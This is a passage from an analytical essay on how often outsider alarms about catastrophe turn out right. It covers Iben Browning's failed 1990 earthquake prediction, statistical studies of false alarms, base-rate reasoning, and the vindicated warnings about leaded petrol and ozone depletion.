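| Magnitude 6 or more | 60% | 78% |
| Magnitude 7 or more | 9% | 14% |

Earthquakes tend to cluster, so the true figures are a little lower. Browning also said "several", and the chance of two or more in five days is about 45%. A match that likely to happen by chance is still a poor reason to credit him with foreseeing an earthquake in San Francisco.

His supporters had a better argument. In 1985 Browning had drawn up a table of dangerous dates, and 17 October 1989 was one of them. But the table also listed 22 other dates between September 1985 and December 1990, so the fair test is how the whole list performed. The panel counted 164 earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more between January 1986 and late September 1990, a period of 1,732 days. Sixteen of Browning's dates fell in that period. The panel allowed him three days on either side of each, or 112 days in all. By chance, those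 days should contain:

164 × 112 ÷ 1,732 ≈ 10.6 earthquakes

The actual number was 12. Someone who picked dates at random would do at least that well more than a third of the time. The panel also found that four volcanic eruptions had begun close to his dates, when chance would give about eight.

Counts this small can't rule out a modest effect. Twelve would not be surprising even if earthquakes were nearly twice as likely in his windows as on other days. But doubling the risk at New Madrid would have raised it only from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30,000.

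Browning's other claimed successes were no better. He told an audience in Portland, Oregon, that Mount St Helens would probably erupt within about a week, and it erupted six days later. But by then the volcano had been active for almost two months, one side was bulging by about two metres a day, and the local newspapers were full of geologists' warnings. The panel found no record that he had predicted the earthquakes in California in 1971 or Nicaragua in 1972.

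Two members of the panel, Arch Johnston and Brian Mitchell, had already dismissed the prediction in a July memo to officials, so the panel was not wholly neutral. This matters little for the count, because anyone with an earthquake catalogue can repeat it.

### Why the alarm spread

The danger at New Madrid was real. Seismologists gave it a 40 to 63% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within 15 years, and people in the region had just seen the damage in San Francisco on television. An honest scientist had to say both that nobody could predict the date and that a damaging earthquake was possible on any day, including 3 December. Spence and colleagues think many people took the second statement to mean that Browning might be right.

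Some specialists think even the official view exaggerates the hazard. The geophysicist Seth Stein, interviewed in EARTH Magazine's *Zombie Science*, says the earthquakes of 1811 and 1812 only cracked a few chimneys in places like St Louis and Nashville. He also complains that modern forecasts of doom recycle old legends, such as the story that the shaking rang church bells in Boston. Browning made a similar claim in December 1989, when he told a Kansas City audience that the shaking rang church bells in New England.

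The press helped spread the alarm from the start. Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the “earthquake”* traces the story in Memphis to a November 1989 newspaper item that called Browning "a scientist who correctly predicted October's San Francisco earthquake". The panel published its findings about that claim nearly a year later.

Officials could have acted sooner. In May 1990 a group of state emergency agencies asked the evaluation council to assess the prediction. The council declined because it thought the prediction scientifically insignificant. It had treated most of the 300 or so predictions it had received since 1977 the same way. The USGS did not ask the council for a full evaluation until 20 September. Some seismologists had spoken out earlier. In January Robert Herrmann, who co-wrote the USGS account, had called the prediction "alarmist and irresponsible". But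 many of his colleagues hoped the story would go away if they ignored it.

Browning had found one supporter with scientific credentials, David Stewart, who had a doctorate in geophysics and directed an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University. In June 1990 Stewart sent officials and seismologists a 13-page memo saying that Browning's success at Loma Prieta was "a verifiable fact" and that chance could not explain his record. Stewart had spoken to people who remembered the forecast, but their memories were poor evidence of what Browning had said. In July the St Louis Post-Dispatch drew on the memo for an article headed "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously", which newspapers across the region repeated.

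Stewart was a geophysicist but not a recognized researcher in earthquake prediction, which put him just outside what Collins and Evans call the core. He told reporters that he did not necessarily agree with Browning and only wanted a proper investigation, which was a reasonable request in June. But on 19 October, the day after the panel had completed one, he said that science had neither verified nor disproved the method. Two days later, newspapers revealed that in 1976 he had publicized a psychic's failed prediction of a magnitude 8 earthquake in North Carolina.

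A magnitude 4.7 earthquake shook the region on 26 September. It was one of nearly 20 earthquakes of about that size since 1900, but many people saw it as a sign that Browning was right. In November NBC showed a drama about an earthquake destroying Los Angeles and advertised it straight after an interview with Browning.

### Insurance, schools and belief

Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their policies. State Farm, a large insurer, received about 2,000 applications a day in the state before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. Schools closed in at least five states, and up to 40,000 pupils in Missouri missed classes that Monday. The National Guard held earthquake drills, and more than 30 television and radio trucks went to New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people.

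These figures overstate how many people believed Browning. Many school districts closed because they expected low attendance, which would have cut their state funding. A USGS team found that most people in the area seemed unsure about the prediction but were taking some precautions "just in case". This could be a sensible response, since bottled water and insurance are useful whenever an earthquake comes. Leaving town for the weekend, as one Arkansas family did, made sense only if an earthquake was more likely then.

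Spence and colleagues had the impression that people around Memphis were calmer because Memphis State University sent out a rebuttal with its safety leaflets. They call this impression subjective, and one of them ran the university's earthquake centre. But the Peabody Hotel in Memphis, usually full at that time of year, was only about 15% occupied.

### What the quiet days proved

No earthquake struck New Madrid. The USGS catalogue lists none of magnitude 6 or more anywhere in the world from 25 November to 10 December. That was an unusually quiet period, since on average there are about five such earthquakes in 16 days.

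Few alarms are as easy to judge as Browning's, because he gave a date and a probability, anyone could check the outcome, and experts had published their assessment beforehand. The Y2K bug also had a fixed date, but in Browning's case preparation can't explain why the predicted disaster didn't happen, because people can't prevent earthquakes.

Even so, the absence of an earthquake at New Madrid was weak evidence against Browning. It was 50% likely if he was right and almost certain if he was wrong, so it should only have halved the odds that he was right. A magnitude 7 earthquake would have been much stronger evidence in his favour, since it was about 30,000 times more likely by his estimate than by the seismologists'.

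He also told Stewart that the tide would certainly pull the trigger, but that a fault would not go off unless it was loaded. This condition gave him an excuse if a fault stayed quiet, so no single quiet fault could refute his theory.

His other forecasts for the same days were a better test. In Stewart's memo, Browning gave New Madrid, Tokyo and the Hayward fault an independent 50% chance each. The chance of at least one earthquake was then:

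1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

All three faults stayed quiet, which had only a 12.5% chance of happening if Browning's probabilities were right. He was also "virtually 100% certain" of a major earthquake somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north, a band that includes Japan, California and much of the Mediterranean. That forecast was wrong, and bad luck can't excuse it because he had claimed to be almost certain.

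The best evidence against Browning was still the panel's work on his method and record, which people could have read in October. That work would have been just as sound if an earthquake had happened to strike New Madrid that week. New Madrid was in real danger of an earthquake, but Browning's warning about the date was unfounded.

### Did the region stay prepared?

Some officials thought the alarm was useful even if it was false. The public safety director of Sikeston, a town near New Madrid, said Browning was doing emergency planners "a great service" because people were finally listening. After the date passed, Stewart resigned as director of his centre, but his dean said the region was better prepared than it had been a year earlier.

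An editorial in the Southeast Missourian agreed that nothing else had spurred so much preparation, but doubted that it would last, and asked when people could throw out their bottled water. To study whether it lasted, the sociologist John Farley began surveying residents about six weeks before the predicted date. A research grant described on Grantome paid for further surveys until more than two years after it. He later told the Southeast Missourian that news coverage of the earthquake risk had fallen substantially since December 1990. The insurance and emergency plans were real gains at the time, but there is little evidence that the alarm made people safer in the long run.

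## How often outsider alarms are wrong

Famous false alarms are a small and unusual sample, so they can't supply a base rate. The American council that evaluates earthquake predictions had received about 300 by 1990, and few people have heard of any of them, except perhaps Iben Browning's. Calculating a base rate would require a rule for what counts as an alarm, a full list of the alarms that fit the rule, and verdicts that both sides would accept.

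Tornado warnings come close to meeting these requirements. Each official warning from the US National Weather Service names a place and a time, so forecasters can check them all. According to *False alarms and close calls*, 76% of the warnings in 2003 were false alarms, and the service aimed to cut this to 70% by 2010. Even these verdicts can be disputed. The paper argues that the figure misstates both the number of false alarms and the forecasters' skill, because it gives no credit for close calls, such as a tornado that narrowly misses the area.

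Nobody seems to have counted how often outsiders who warn of catastrophe are wrong. Researchers have done so for other kinds of warning, and their results vary widely.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) drew up the list of 88 alleged false alarms in regulation in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and accepted only four as false alarms. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books, written mainly by critics of regulation.

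Hansen and Tickner then checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there were none, they used reviews by national agencies, and failing those, journal articles. When the authorities disagreed, they usually did not count the case as a genuine false alarm. Their 2013 chapter lists all 88 verdicts.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
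| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| No government regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only some of the possible harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the four genuine cases was the American swine flu programme of 1976. Another was southern corn leaf blight, which had devastated the American maize crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected the blight to return. The blight did return but caused much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. In the third case, the government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, after tests found that saccharin caused bladder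 cancer in rats. Later research indicated that the mechanism does not apply to humans.

The fourth was food irradiation, which kills pests and bacteria. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no new uses until the 1980s. In 1981 a World Health Organization review found that food treated with moderate doses was safe to eat.

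Scientists and officials were the main source of concern in all four cases, so these cases provide very little evidence about outsiders. The corn blight was a real disease, but the department overestimated its damage, so that alarm was overblown rather than unfounded.

Cox objected that the study called risks real for poor reasons. In some cases it was enough that a company had contaminated its own product, or that nobody knew a safe level of exposure. In others, the study treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts, including one about how much contaminated soil children swallow. It also treated statistical links between exposures and diseases as proof of causation. Cox argued that such criteria could make even a non-existent risk look real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

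Hansen and his co-authors replied in the same issue of the journal. In their later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that the classification is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. But they argue that anyone can repeat the exercise using their published criteria, and that with so many cases the main finding should hold despite some errors.

Some of the verdicts look wrong, in both directions. Monosodium glutamate, a flavouring, is listed as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as safe. Mad cow disease is listed as unsettled, although the human form had killed more than 150 people in Britain. Cox's objection is therefore fair, but reversing the result would take a great many such errors. Even if every unsettled case proved harmless, the number of genuine false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the total.

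The figures 4 in 88 and 36 in 88 are not rates of false alarms, because Hansen and colleagues began with cases that somebody had already called false. They therefore left out warnings that nobody disputes, such as those about thalidomide. The study also counted regulations, which can follow warnings from insiders as well as outsiders. It excluded false alarms that governments ignored, which would include many outsider alarms.

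The study is better evidence about the people who compile lists of false alarms. If its verdicts are roughly right, these people listed 28 real risks as false alarms, including the destruction of the ozone layer and global warming. A long list of past scares therefore doesn't prove that many alarms were wrong until someone has checked the entries.

### Health scares, cancer clusters and dated apocalypses

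Allan Mazur's list of health warnings is a fairer sample. Edward Lawless compiled the original list from public controversies between 1948 and 1971, whether or not the alarms proved true. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that he judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share of mistaken warnings could be anywhere from about 26% to 59%, because there are so few cases.

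Researchers also disagree about which alarms were false, so the totals are less certain than they look. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of their 88 alleged false alarms to Mazur's book, and they accept none of the seven as a genuine false alarm. They count two of them, mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, as real risks. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since they counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted. But if researchers still disagree about these two cases after 30 years, they are unlikely to agree about every alarm on a longer list.

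The warnings Mazur studied came from scientists, officials and citizens' groups. The best record of alarms raised mainly by outsiders concerns cancer clusters. Residents notice that several neighbours have cancer, suspect a local cause such as a landfill, and ask the health department to investigate. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 of these investigations from 1990 to 2011, which covered 567 types or groups of cancer that people were worried about.

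Investigators confirmed an unusually high rate in 72 of the 567, or 13%. They found some link with a suspected exposure in three investigations, and a clear cause in only one, which examined a cluster of cancers of the lining of the lung around Charleston, South Carolina. Twelve of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard, and shipyard workers were already known to be at risk from asbestos. The other two links, both involving childhood cancers, in Massachusetts and New Jersey, were much less certain, and each appeared in only one sex.

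Even the 13% may be too high. At the usual 5% significance level, 567 tests could produce 14 to 28 apparent excesses by chance alone. Residents also tend to draw a cluster's boundary after seeing where the cases are, which epidemiologists compare to firing at a barn and then painting a target around the bullet hole.

The list has gaps that bias it in both directions. American health agencies receive 1,000 to 2,000 inquiries about disease clusters a year and settle most by telephone, so the weakest alarms never reach a formal investigation. But Goodman and colleagues also excluded workplace clusters and investigations that began with a known hazard, such as a chemical spill, where a worried outsider is more likely to be right. Twelve states supplied no reports, and New York keeps most of its reports private.

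A failure to find a cause doesn't prove there was none. A neighbourhood has few patients, and records of what they breathed or drank decades earlier are usually poor. *Cancer Cluster Investigations* notes that such studies can't demonstrate causality anyway. Many of the alarms are therefore unresolved rather than false. But the figures show that when people notice a worrying pattern near home, experts who look for it usually don't find it.

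The alarms closest in scale to a global catastrophe are the climate forecasts collected in *Apocalypse now* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021), which covers predictions of a climate-related apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. Rode and Fischbeck's university gives the total as 79 in its summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, 48 of the predictions had passed their dates, and all 48 had failed. Forecasts made before 2000 and those made afterwards both put the disaster about 20 years away on average.

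These 48 forecasts aren't independent, because people such as Paul Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles made several each. If they were independent, the result would be hard to explain unless fewer than about 6% of such forecasts come true. Some may also have been deadlines for action. Someone who says the world has ten years to prevent an eventual collapse isn't proved wrong when ten years pass without one.

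The failures don't count against climate science either. Fischbeck says the forecasts usually go wrong in moving from a physical change, such as a rise in sea level, to its consequences for people, who can adapt. Scientists were more careful to mention uncertainty, doing so in 81% of their forecasts, compared with fewer than half for non-scientists. But the collection contains no successful forecasts, so we can't tell from it whether scientists were right more often.

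The share of true alarms thus ranges from 58% for Mazur's health warnings to 13% or less for cancer clusters and zero for predictions of climate apocalypse whose dates have passed. The last two figures suggest that outsiders' alarms, and dated forecasts of doom, are usually wrong. It matters a great deal whether one in ten or one in a thousand outsider warnings of catastrophe is right, but we can't tell which from these two figures.

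### Alarms missing from the record

Any list that people compile from memory or newspapers will be incomplete and will tend to leave out false alarms, because most of them attract little attention and are soon forgotten, like the hundreds of earthquake predictions that the council filed away. After a disaster, investigators search the archives for anyone who foresaw it and nearly always find somebody, but they rarely count the similar warnings that were not followed by a disaster. This makes outsiders look more reliable than they are.

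Other omissions make outsiders look worse. Once scientists confirm a warning, it becomes part of ordinary science, and people may forget that an outsider gave it. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist, not as a researcher at a scientific institution. Anyone who remembers her as a scientist will count her warning as a success for insiders. By contrast, the 1959 cranberry scare over traces of weedkiller remains an example of public panic.

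People also count some averted harms as false alarms, as many did with the Y2K faults in business software. These cases become more common when people act on sound warnings more often.

These errors partly offset one another, but no one knows by how much. Forgotten false alarms probably far outnumber forgotten successes, because raising an alarm is easy. Counting even the most trivial false alarms would push the base rate of correct alarms towards zero, but we would learn little from that rate about alarms serious enough to make specialists investigate.

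### Extinctions that nobody could record

A list of past alarms about human extinction also can't include any that came true, because nobody would be left to record them. AI Impacts found five cases in which scientists considered whether their own research might end the world, and for this reason none of the five could contain a confirmed disaster.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow", and argue that it leads people who estimate extinction risk from history to underestimate it. The Cold Button Issues blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the idea to prophets of doom. It argues that survivors would see only failed predictions even if the predictions were good and most worlds like this one had ended.

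One reader disagreed and offered a thought experiment. Someone tosses a biased coin many times, and each time it lands heads, a blue tile may turn red. People whose tiles stay blue have on average seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest, which is a reason to adjust their estimates upwards. But a tile is also more likely to stay blue if the coin rarely lands heads, which is a reason to adjust them downwards. The two effects cancel exactly, so someone who has watched every toss learns nothing more about the coin from the colour of the tile and should just count the heads. By the same reasoning, someone who knows how many catastrophes have occurred learns nothing more about the risk from being alive.

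The blog's author answered that the cases differ, because a person can see a red tile but nobody can observe their own extinction. How much this matters is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that a threat would certainly kill everyone if it struck, and that its chance of striking is either 1% or 10% a year. The chance of getting through 50 years is then:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%, or 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

On the reader's view, 50 safe years favour the lower risk by more than 100 to 1. On the other view, they favour neither risk, because anyone able to look back would see 50 safe years whether the risk was the higher or the lower one.

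Survival can be evidence even when nobody could have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner has every reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have noticed anything if they had killed him. Philosophers still dispute whether the same reasoning applies to the existence of observers in general. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided that question when assessing collider risk by using evidence from distant planets and stars.

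The dispute affects only a small part of the record. If the predicted famine in India, computer failure or Missouri earthquake had happened, plenty of people would have survived to confirm the warning. Even the chemists who analysed polywater would have lived to report a different result. Catastrophes that kill most but not all people also leave witnesses, so if such threats were common, history should contain more near-extinctions than it does. This reasoning does not apply to a danger that would kill either everyone or no one.

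### From a base rate to a decision

No count gives a base rate for outsider alarms, so the numbers that follow are assumptions chosen to show how much a base rate matters. Matthews (2025) writes that interpreting a positive cancer test requires knowing how often the test gives false alarms, how often it misses real cases, and the base rate.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 outsider alarms are true, a base rate of 1%. Suppose also that specialists examine each alarm, and that they find serious grounds for concern in half of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Their finding then has a likelihood ratio of 50 ÷ 5, or 10. They would flag 5 of the 10 true alarms and about 50 of the 990 false ones, so the chance that a flagged alarm is true is:

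5 ÷ (5 + 49.5) ≈ 9%

The same calculation is quicker with odds, because the odds after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With a base rate of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise from 5:95 to 50:95, or a probability of about 34%.

| Assumed base rate | Evidence against the alarm (ratio 0.1) | No useful evidence (ratio 1) | Good evidence for it (ratio 10) | Very strong evidence for it (ratio 100) |
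|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 20% | 71% | 96% |

The base rate matters in every column, but strong evidence can outweigh it. Even if only one in a hundred alarms of a given class is right, a particular alarm is as likely as not to be true if the evidence for it is strong enough. An alarm from a class that is right a fifth of the time is probably not worth much worry if a careful study counts against it.

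What to do about an alarm also depends on costs. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is true, *L* is the loss it predicts and *C* is the cost of preventing that loss, prevention pays on average when:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

A low base rate is a starting point for estimating the probability that an alarm is true, but the decision to act also depends on the cost of prevention and the size of the loss. If prevention costs a hundredth of the loss, it is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1%. An alarm with a 9% chance of being true easily passes this test, although it is about ten times more likely to be false than true. Someone can therefore be right to act on an alarm they think is probably false.

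*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why the body so often overreacts. Vomiting or a burst of anxiety does little harm, while failing to respond to a real poison or predator can be fatal, so a well-adjusted defence will produce many false alarms. Better information can reduce false alarms without any loss of safety, which is a good reason to investigate an alarm before committing to full protection.

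Talbot Page made a similar case for public policy in 1978. According to the National Academies, he argued that regulators should balance the consequences of wrongly calling a substance safe against those of wrongly calling it dangerous, rather than try to avoid only one kind of error. The National Academies also point out that real risks are seldom all or nothing, and that caution can use up scarce resources and create new dangers.

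These complications raise the threshold for responding. If a response costs a hundredth of the loss and works only half the time, an alarm needs more than a 2% chance of being true to justify it, rather than 1%. Costs also add up over many alarms. Even if prevention always worked, a government that spent a hundredth of the loss on each of 100 alarms, each with a 1% chance of being true, would spend as much as it could expect to save by preventing one disaster.

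The rule gives strange results when the loss is the whole human race. *C* ÷ *L* is then so close to zero that almost any alarm seems to justify almost any expense, even when two alarms call for opposite actions. The writer Pearl Buck nevertheless recalled that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, had set a very low limit: he would have stopped work if the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, later denied that there had been any such chance, saying ignition was impossible.

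The swine flu programme shows how the rule works with real costs. Officials expected to spend $135 million on vaccine. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States an estimated $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of a similar loss, it was worth the money at any chance of a pandemic above roughly 2 to 3.5%. Given what experts believed in March 1976, the chance was easily high enough.

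But the programme had consequences that the officials had not foreseen. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six deaths. The syndrome was several times more common among vaccinated people. Lawsuits added about $100 million, which brought the total cost to at least $224 million and raised the threshold to between 3 and 6%. The true threshold was higher still, because no vaccine would have prevented every case of flu.

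More false alarms are acceptable when the precaution is inexpensive. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* gives the example of updating an alert to doctors, which costs little and is useful even if the predicted outbreak never comes. Moving large numbers of staff and supplies requires more confidence. In 1976 the comparable precaution was to store the vaccine, but officials rejected this suggestion because they thought distribution would take too long. In 1957 the influenza had arrived early, and doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the worst outbreaks began.

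## What separated false alarms from vindicated ones

A base rate treats every alarm in a class alike, so it can't show which ones are true. To tell them apart, people need a feature, visible before the disaster, that true alarms usually have and false ones usually lack. Finding one means comparing the six earlier episodes with outsider alarms that proved right, such as the well-documented warnings about lead in petrol and the ozone layer.

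### A geochemist and the lead industry

In the 1950s Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), worked out that the Earth is 4.55 billion years old by counting lead atoms, but stray lead kept getting into his samples. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* describes how he searched for the source. Off California, he and his colleagues found much more lead at the surface of the sea than deeper down, which suggested that it was falling from the air. Contamination in snow high on Mount Lassen, in California, was 10 to 100 times worse than at sea. Refiners were adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Lead atoms come in several weights, called isotopes, in proportions that vary from one ore to another. The proportions in the snow matched those in Los Angeles air and San Diego petrol, but not those in prehistoric sediment from the sea floor.

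In a medical journal in September 1965, Patterson estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, and wrote that the average resident was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from that October, gave the average concentration in blood as 0.25 parts per million and the recognized threshold for poisoning as 0.5 to 0.8.

Patterson was an expert on lead in rocks and seawater, but an outsider on what it does to people. The leading authority on that was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist. His laboratory depended on industry money, and he was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Kehoe held that lead was a natural part of the human body because he had found it in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and then in Mexican villagers who lived far from any industry. Needleman (1998),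 in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, points out that both groups had been exposed to lead, the workers by being in the same contaminated factory and the villagers by cooking in and eating from lead-glazed pottery.

The journal had asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology and advised the editor to print the paper so that everyone could see its faults. A longer letter from September 1965, now in the online archive ToxicDocs (1965), contains better arguments. Kehoe granted that modern people were exposed to considerably more lead than primitive people, but said that adults get rid of about as much as they take in. He also said he had never seen an untreated patient fall ill from ordinary lead compounds with less than 0.8 parts per million in the blood. He was right that Patterson had measured contamination and not illness. Patterson inferred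 the harm by reasoning that humans had evolved with hardly any lead in their bodies, and that a poison's effects increase gradually with the dose, starting below the level where a doctor can see them.

Specialists had raised the same alarm 40 years earlier. In 1925, after the additive had killed several workers who made it, the US Surgeon General held a conference on its safety. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Kehoe answered that the company would stop selling it if anyone showed an actual hazard. In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) argues that this put the burden of proof on the critics while the industry controlled most of the research. In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and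 Gee recount that a government committee then studied 252 people in seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. The committee warned that longer use might reveal harm and said the research must continue, and the industry paid for all of that research for the next 40 years.

After his 1965 paper, Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some Caltech trustees tried to get him fired. This account relies partly on a letter from Patterson to Herbert Needleman, who also researched lead and was on the same side of the dispute. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences panel reported no evidence of harm from low levels of lead. The academy had left Patterson off the panel and let industry scientists draft parts of its report. A second panel in 1980 included him.

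By then, two kinds of measurement had largely settled the question. In 1979 Needleman and colleagues published a study of milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, in which those with more lead had lower IQs. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the lead in the average American's blood fell by 37%. That could hardly have happened if most of the lead in people's blood were natural. Later research found harm to children at about 5 micrograms per decilitre of blood, a fifth of Patterson's 1965 average of about 25.

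This evidence came about 15 years after Patterson's paper and 55 years after Henderson's prediction. Lead began to disappear from petrol before the medical argument was over, because it also ruins catalytic converters. General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit converters to new cars, eight years after selling Ethyl.

### Two chemists and the ozone layer

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, had long worked on radioactive atoms. In 1973 he and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, began to study what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in aerosol cans and refrigerators. The British scientist James Lovelock had found roughly as much of one CFC in the air as industry had ever made. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalled that neither he nor Molina had significant experience with atmospheric chemistry.

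They went through the ways in which air normally loses a gas. Visible light doesn't break CFCs apart, rain doesn't wash them out, and they lack the carbon-hydrogen bonds that make most carbon compounds easy to oxidize. They therefore last for decades, until they drift up to about 25 or 30 kilometres and meet ultraviolet light energetic enough to split them. This frees chlorine atoms, which react with ozone:

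Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom that destroys an ozone molecule emerges unchanged and can destroy another. Rowland and Molina calculated that each atom would destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules, and industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year. At first they thought they had made a huge mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* reports that Rowland told his wife the work was going very well, then added, "It just means, I think, the end of the world." They published their theory in June 1974. That September, Rowland warned that a tenth of the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, could disappear within 50 years.

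Rowland and Molina were closer to the relevant field than Patterson was to toxicology. Two other scientists had already found the chlorine reactions in 1973 while studying volcanoes and rocket exhaust. Paul Crutzen, an ozone expert, invited Rowland to lecture in Stockholm before their paper appeared. In the autumn after it was published, the National Academy of Sciences set up the first of several committees that supported the theory.

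Most of the resistance came from manufacturers. The largest, DuPont, promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop producing CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Kehoe had made a similar promise about lead. The president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB was behind the criticism of CFCs.

In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The amount of CFC at each height closely matched what Rowland and Molina had calculated the year before. This match confirmed that CFCs break up where the theory predicted, but not that ozone was disappearing. In the early 1980s the danger seemed to recede. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), computer models then predicted only small long-term losses, and measurements of ozone showed no significant trend.

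In May 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen from at least 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. Nobody had predicted so severe a loss. The chlorine came from CFCs, as Rowland and Molina had said, but the loss also depended on reactions on the surface of icy clouds, which they had not considered. In March 1988 NASA reported that ozone over the United States had fallen by 2.3% since 1969, and by up to 6.2% in winter. According to OpenMind, DuPont's president told the Senate in 1988 that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. After the NASA report, the company promised to phase out CFCs.

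It therefore took 11 years to find severe damage and 14 for the largest manufacturer to give way. Crutzen, Molina and Rowland shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its stricter amendments are largely why the world has not lost a tenth of its ozone layer. The evidence that action averted a catastrophe is stronger for ozone than for Y2K, because scientists measured the damage as it began.

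### Eight cases and eight markers

The table compares these two alarms with the six earlier episodes on eight features that might separate true alarms from false ones. For Y2K, it covers only the claim that normal life would end, since the warnings about business software were largely right. The fourth column is a rough count of the unproved assumptions that had to be true for the disaster to happen.

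| Alarm | Specified mechanism | Natural test | Unproved conditions | New measurements | Experts who examined it | Warners' credentials | Who stood to gain | Fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangelets | Yes | Against | 4 | Weakened it | Rejected it | Slight | Physicists, from denial | No |
| Black holes | Yes | Against | 3 | Weakened it | Rejected it | Chaos theorist, astrophysicist | Physicists, from denial | Only a rough one |
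| Y2K collapse | Yes | Mostly against by late 1999 | 2 | Weakened it | Moved away from it | Mixed | Sellers of repairs, from alarm | Yes |
| Mass famine | Yes | None | 2 | Weakened it, except in the mid-1970s | Divided, then moved away | Biologist, agronomist | Hardly anyone | Yes |
| Polywater and nanomachines | Yes | Against, but imperfect | 2 for polywater, at least 3 for nanomachines | Disproved polywater; little to measure for nanomachines | Mostly rejected it | Physicist, engineer, programmer | Nanotechnology researchers, from denial | No |
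| Browning's earthquake | Yes | Against | 2 | Weakened it | Rejected it | Doctorate in zoology | Browning, from alarm | Yes |
| Lead in petrol | Yes | Disputed | 1 | Strengthened it | Divided for 15 years, then accepted it | Eminent geochemist | Lead and petrol companies, from denial | No |
| Ozone layer | Yes | None | 2 | Strengthened it, after a lull | Mostly accepted it early | Chemists | CFC makers, from denial | Only a rough one |

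All eight alarms specified a mechanism, so having one doesn't distinguish the vindicated alarms, lead and ozone, from the other six. A mechanism still matters because it gives specialists something to check.

Judging alarms by credentials works little better. It gives the right result for strangelets, lead and ozone, but it would have led people to trust Ehrlich, Browning and the professor who feared black holes. It also gives the wrong result for runaway matter and no clear result for Y2K, where both computer scientists and survivalists raised the alarm. A narrower test is whether the outsider has a relevant skill the specialists lack. Patterson knew little biology, but he could measure lead far more accurately than the toxicologists could. Ehrlich's mistake was about farming, though he understood population growth. This test works better, but it is easier to apply once one knows which skill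 mattered.

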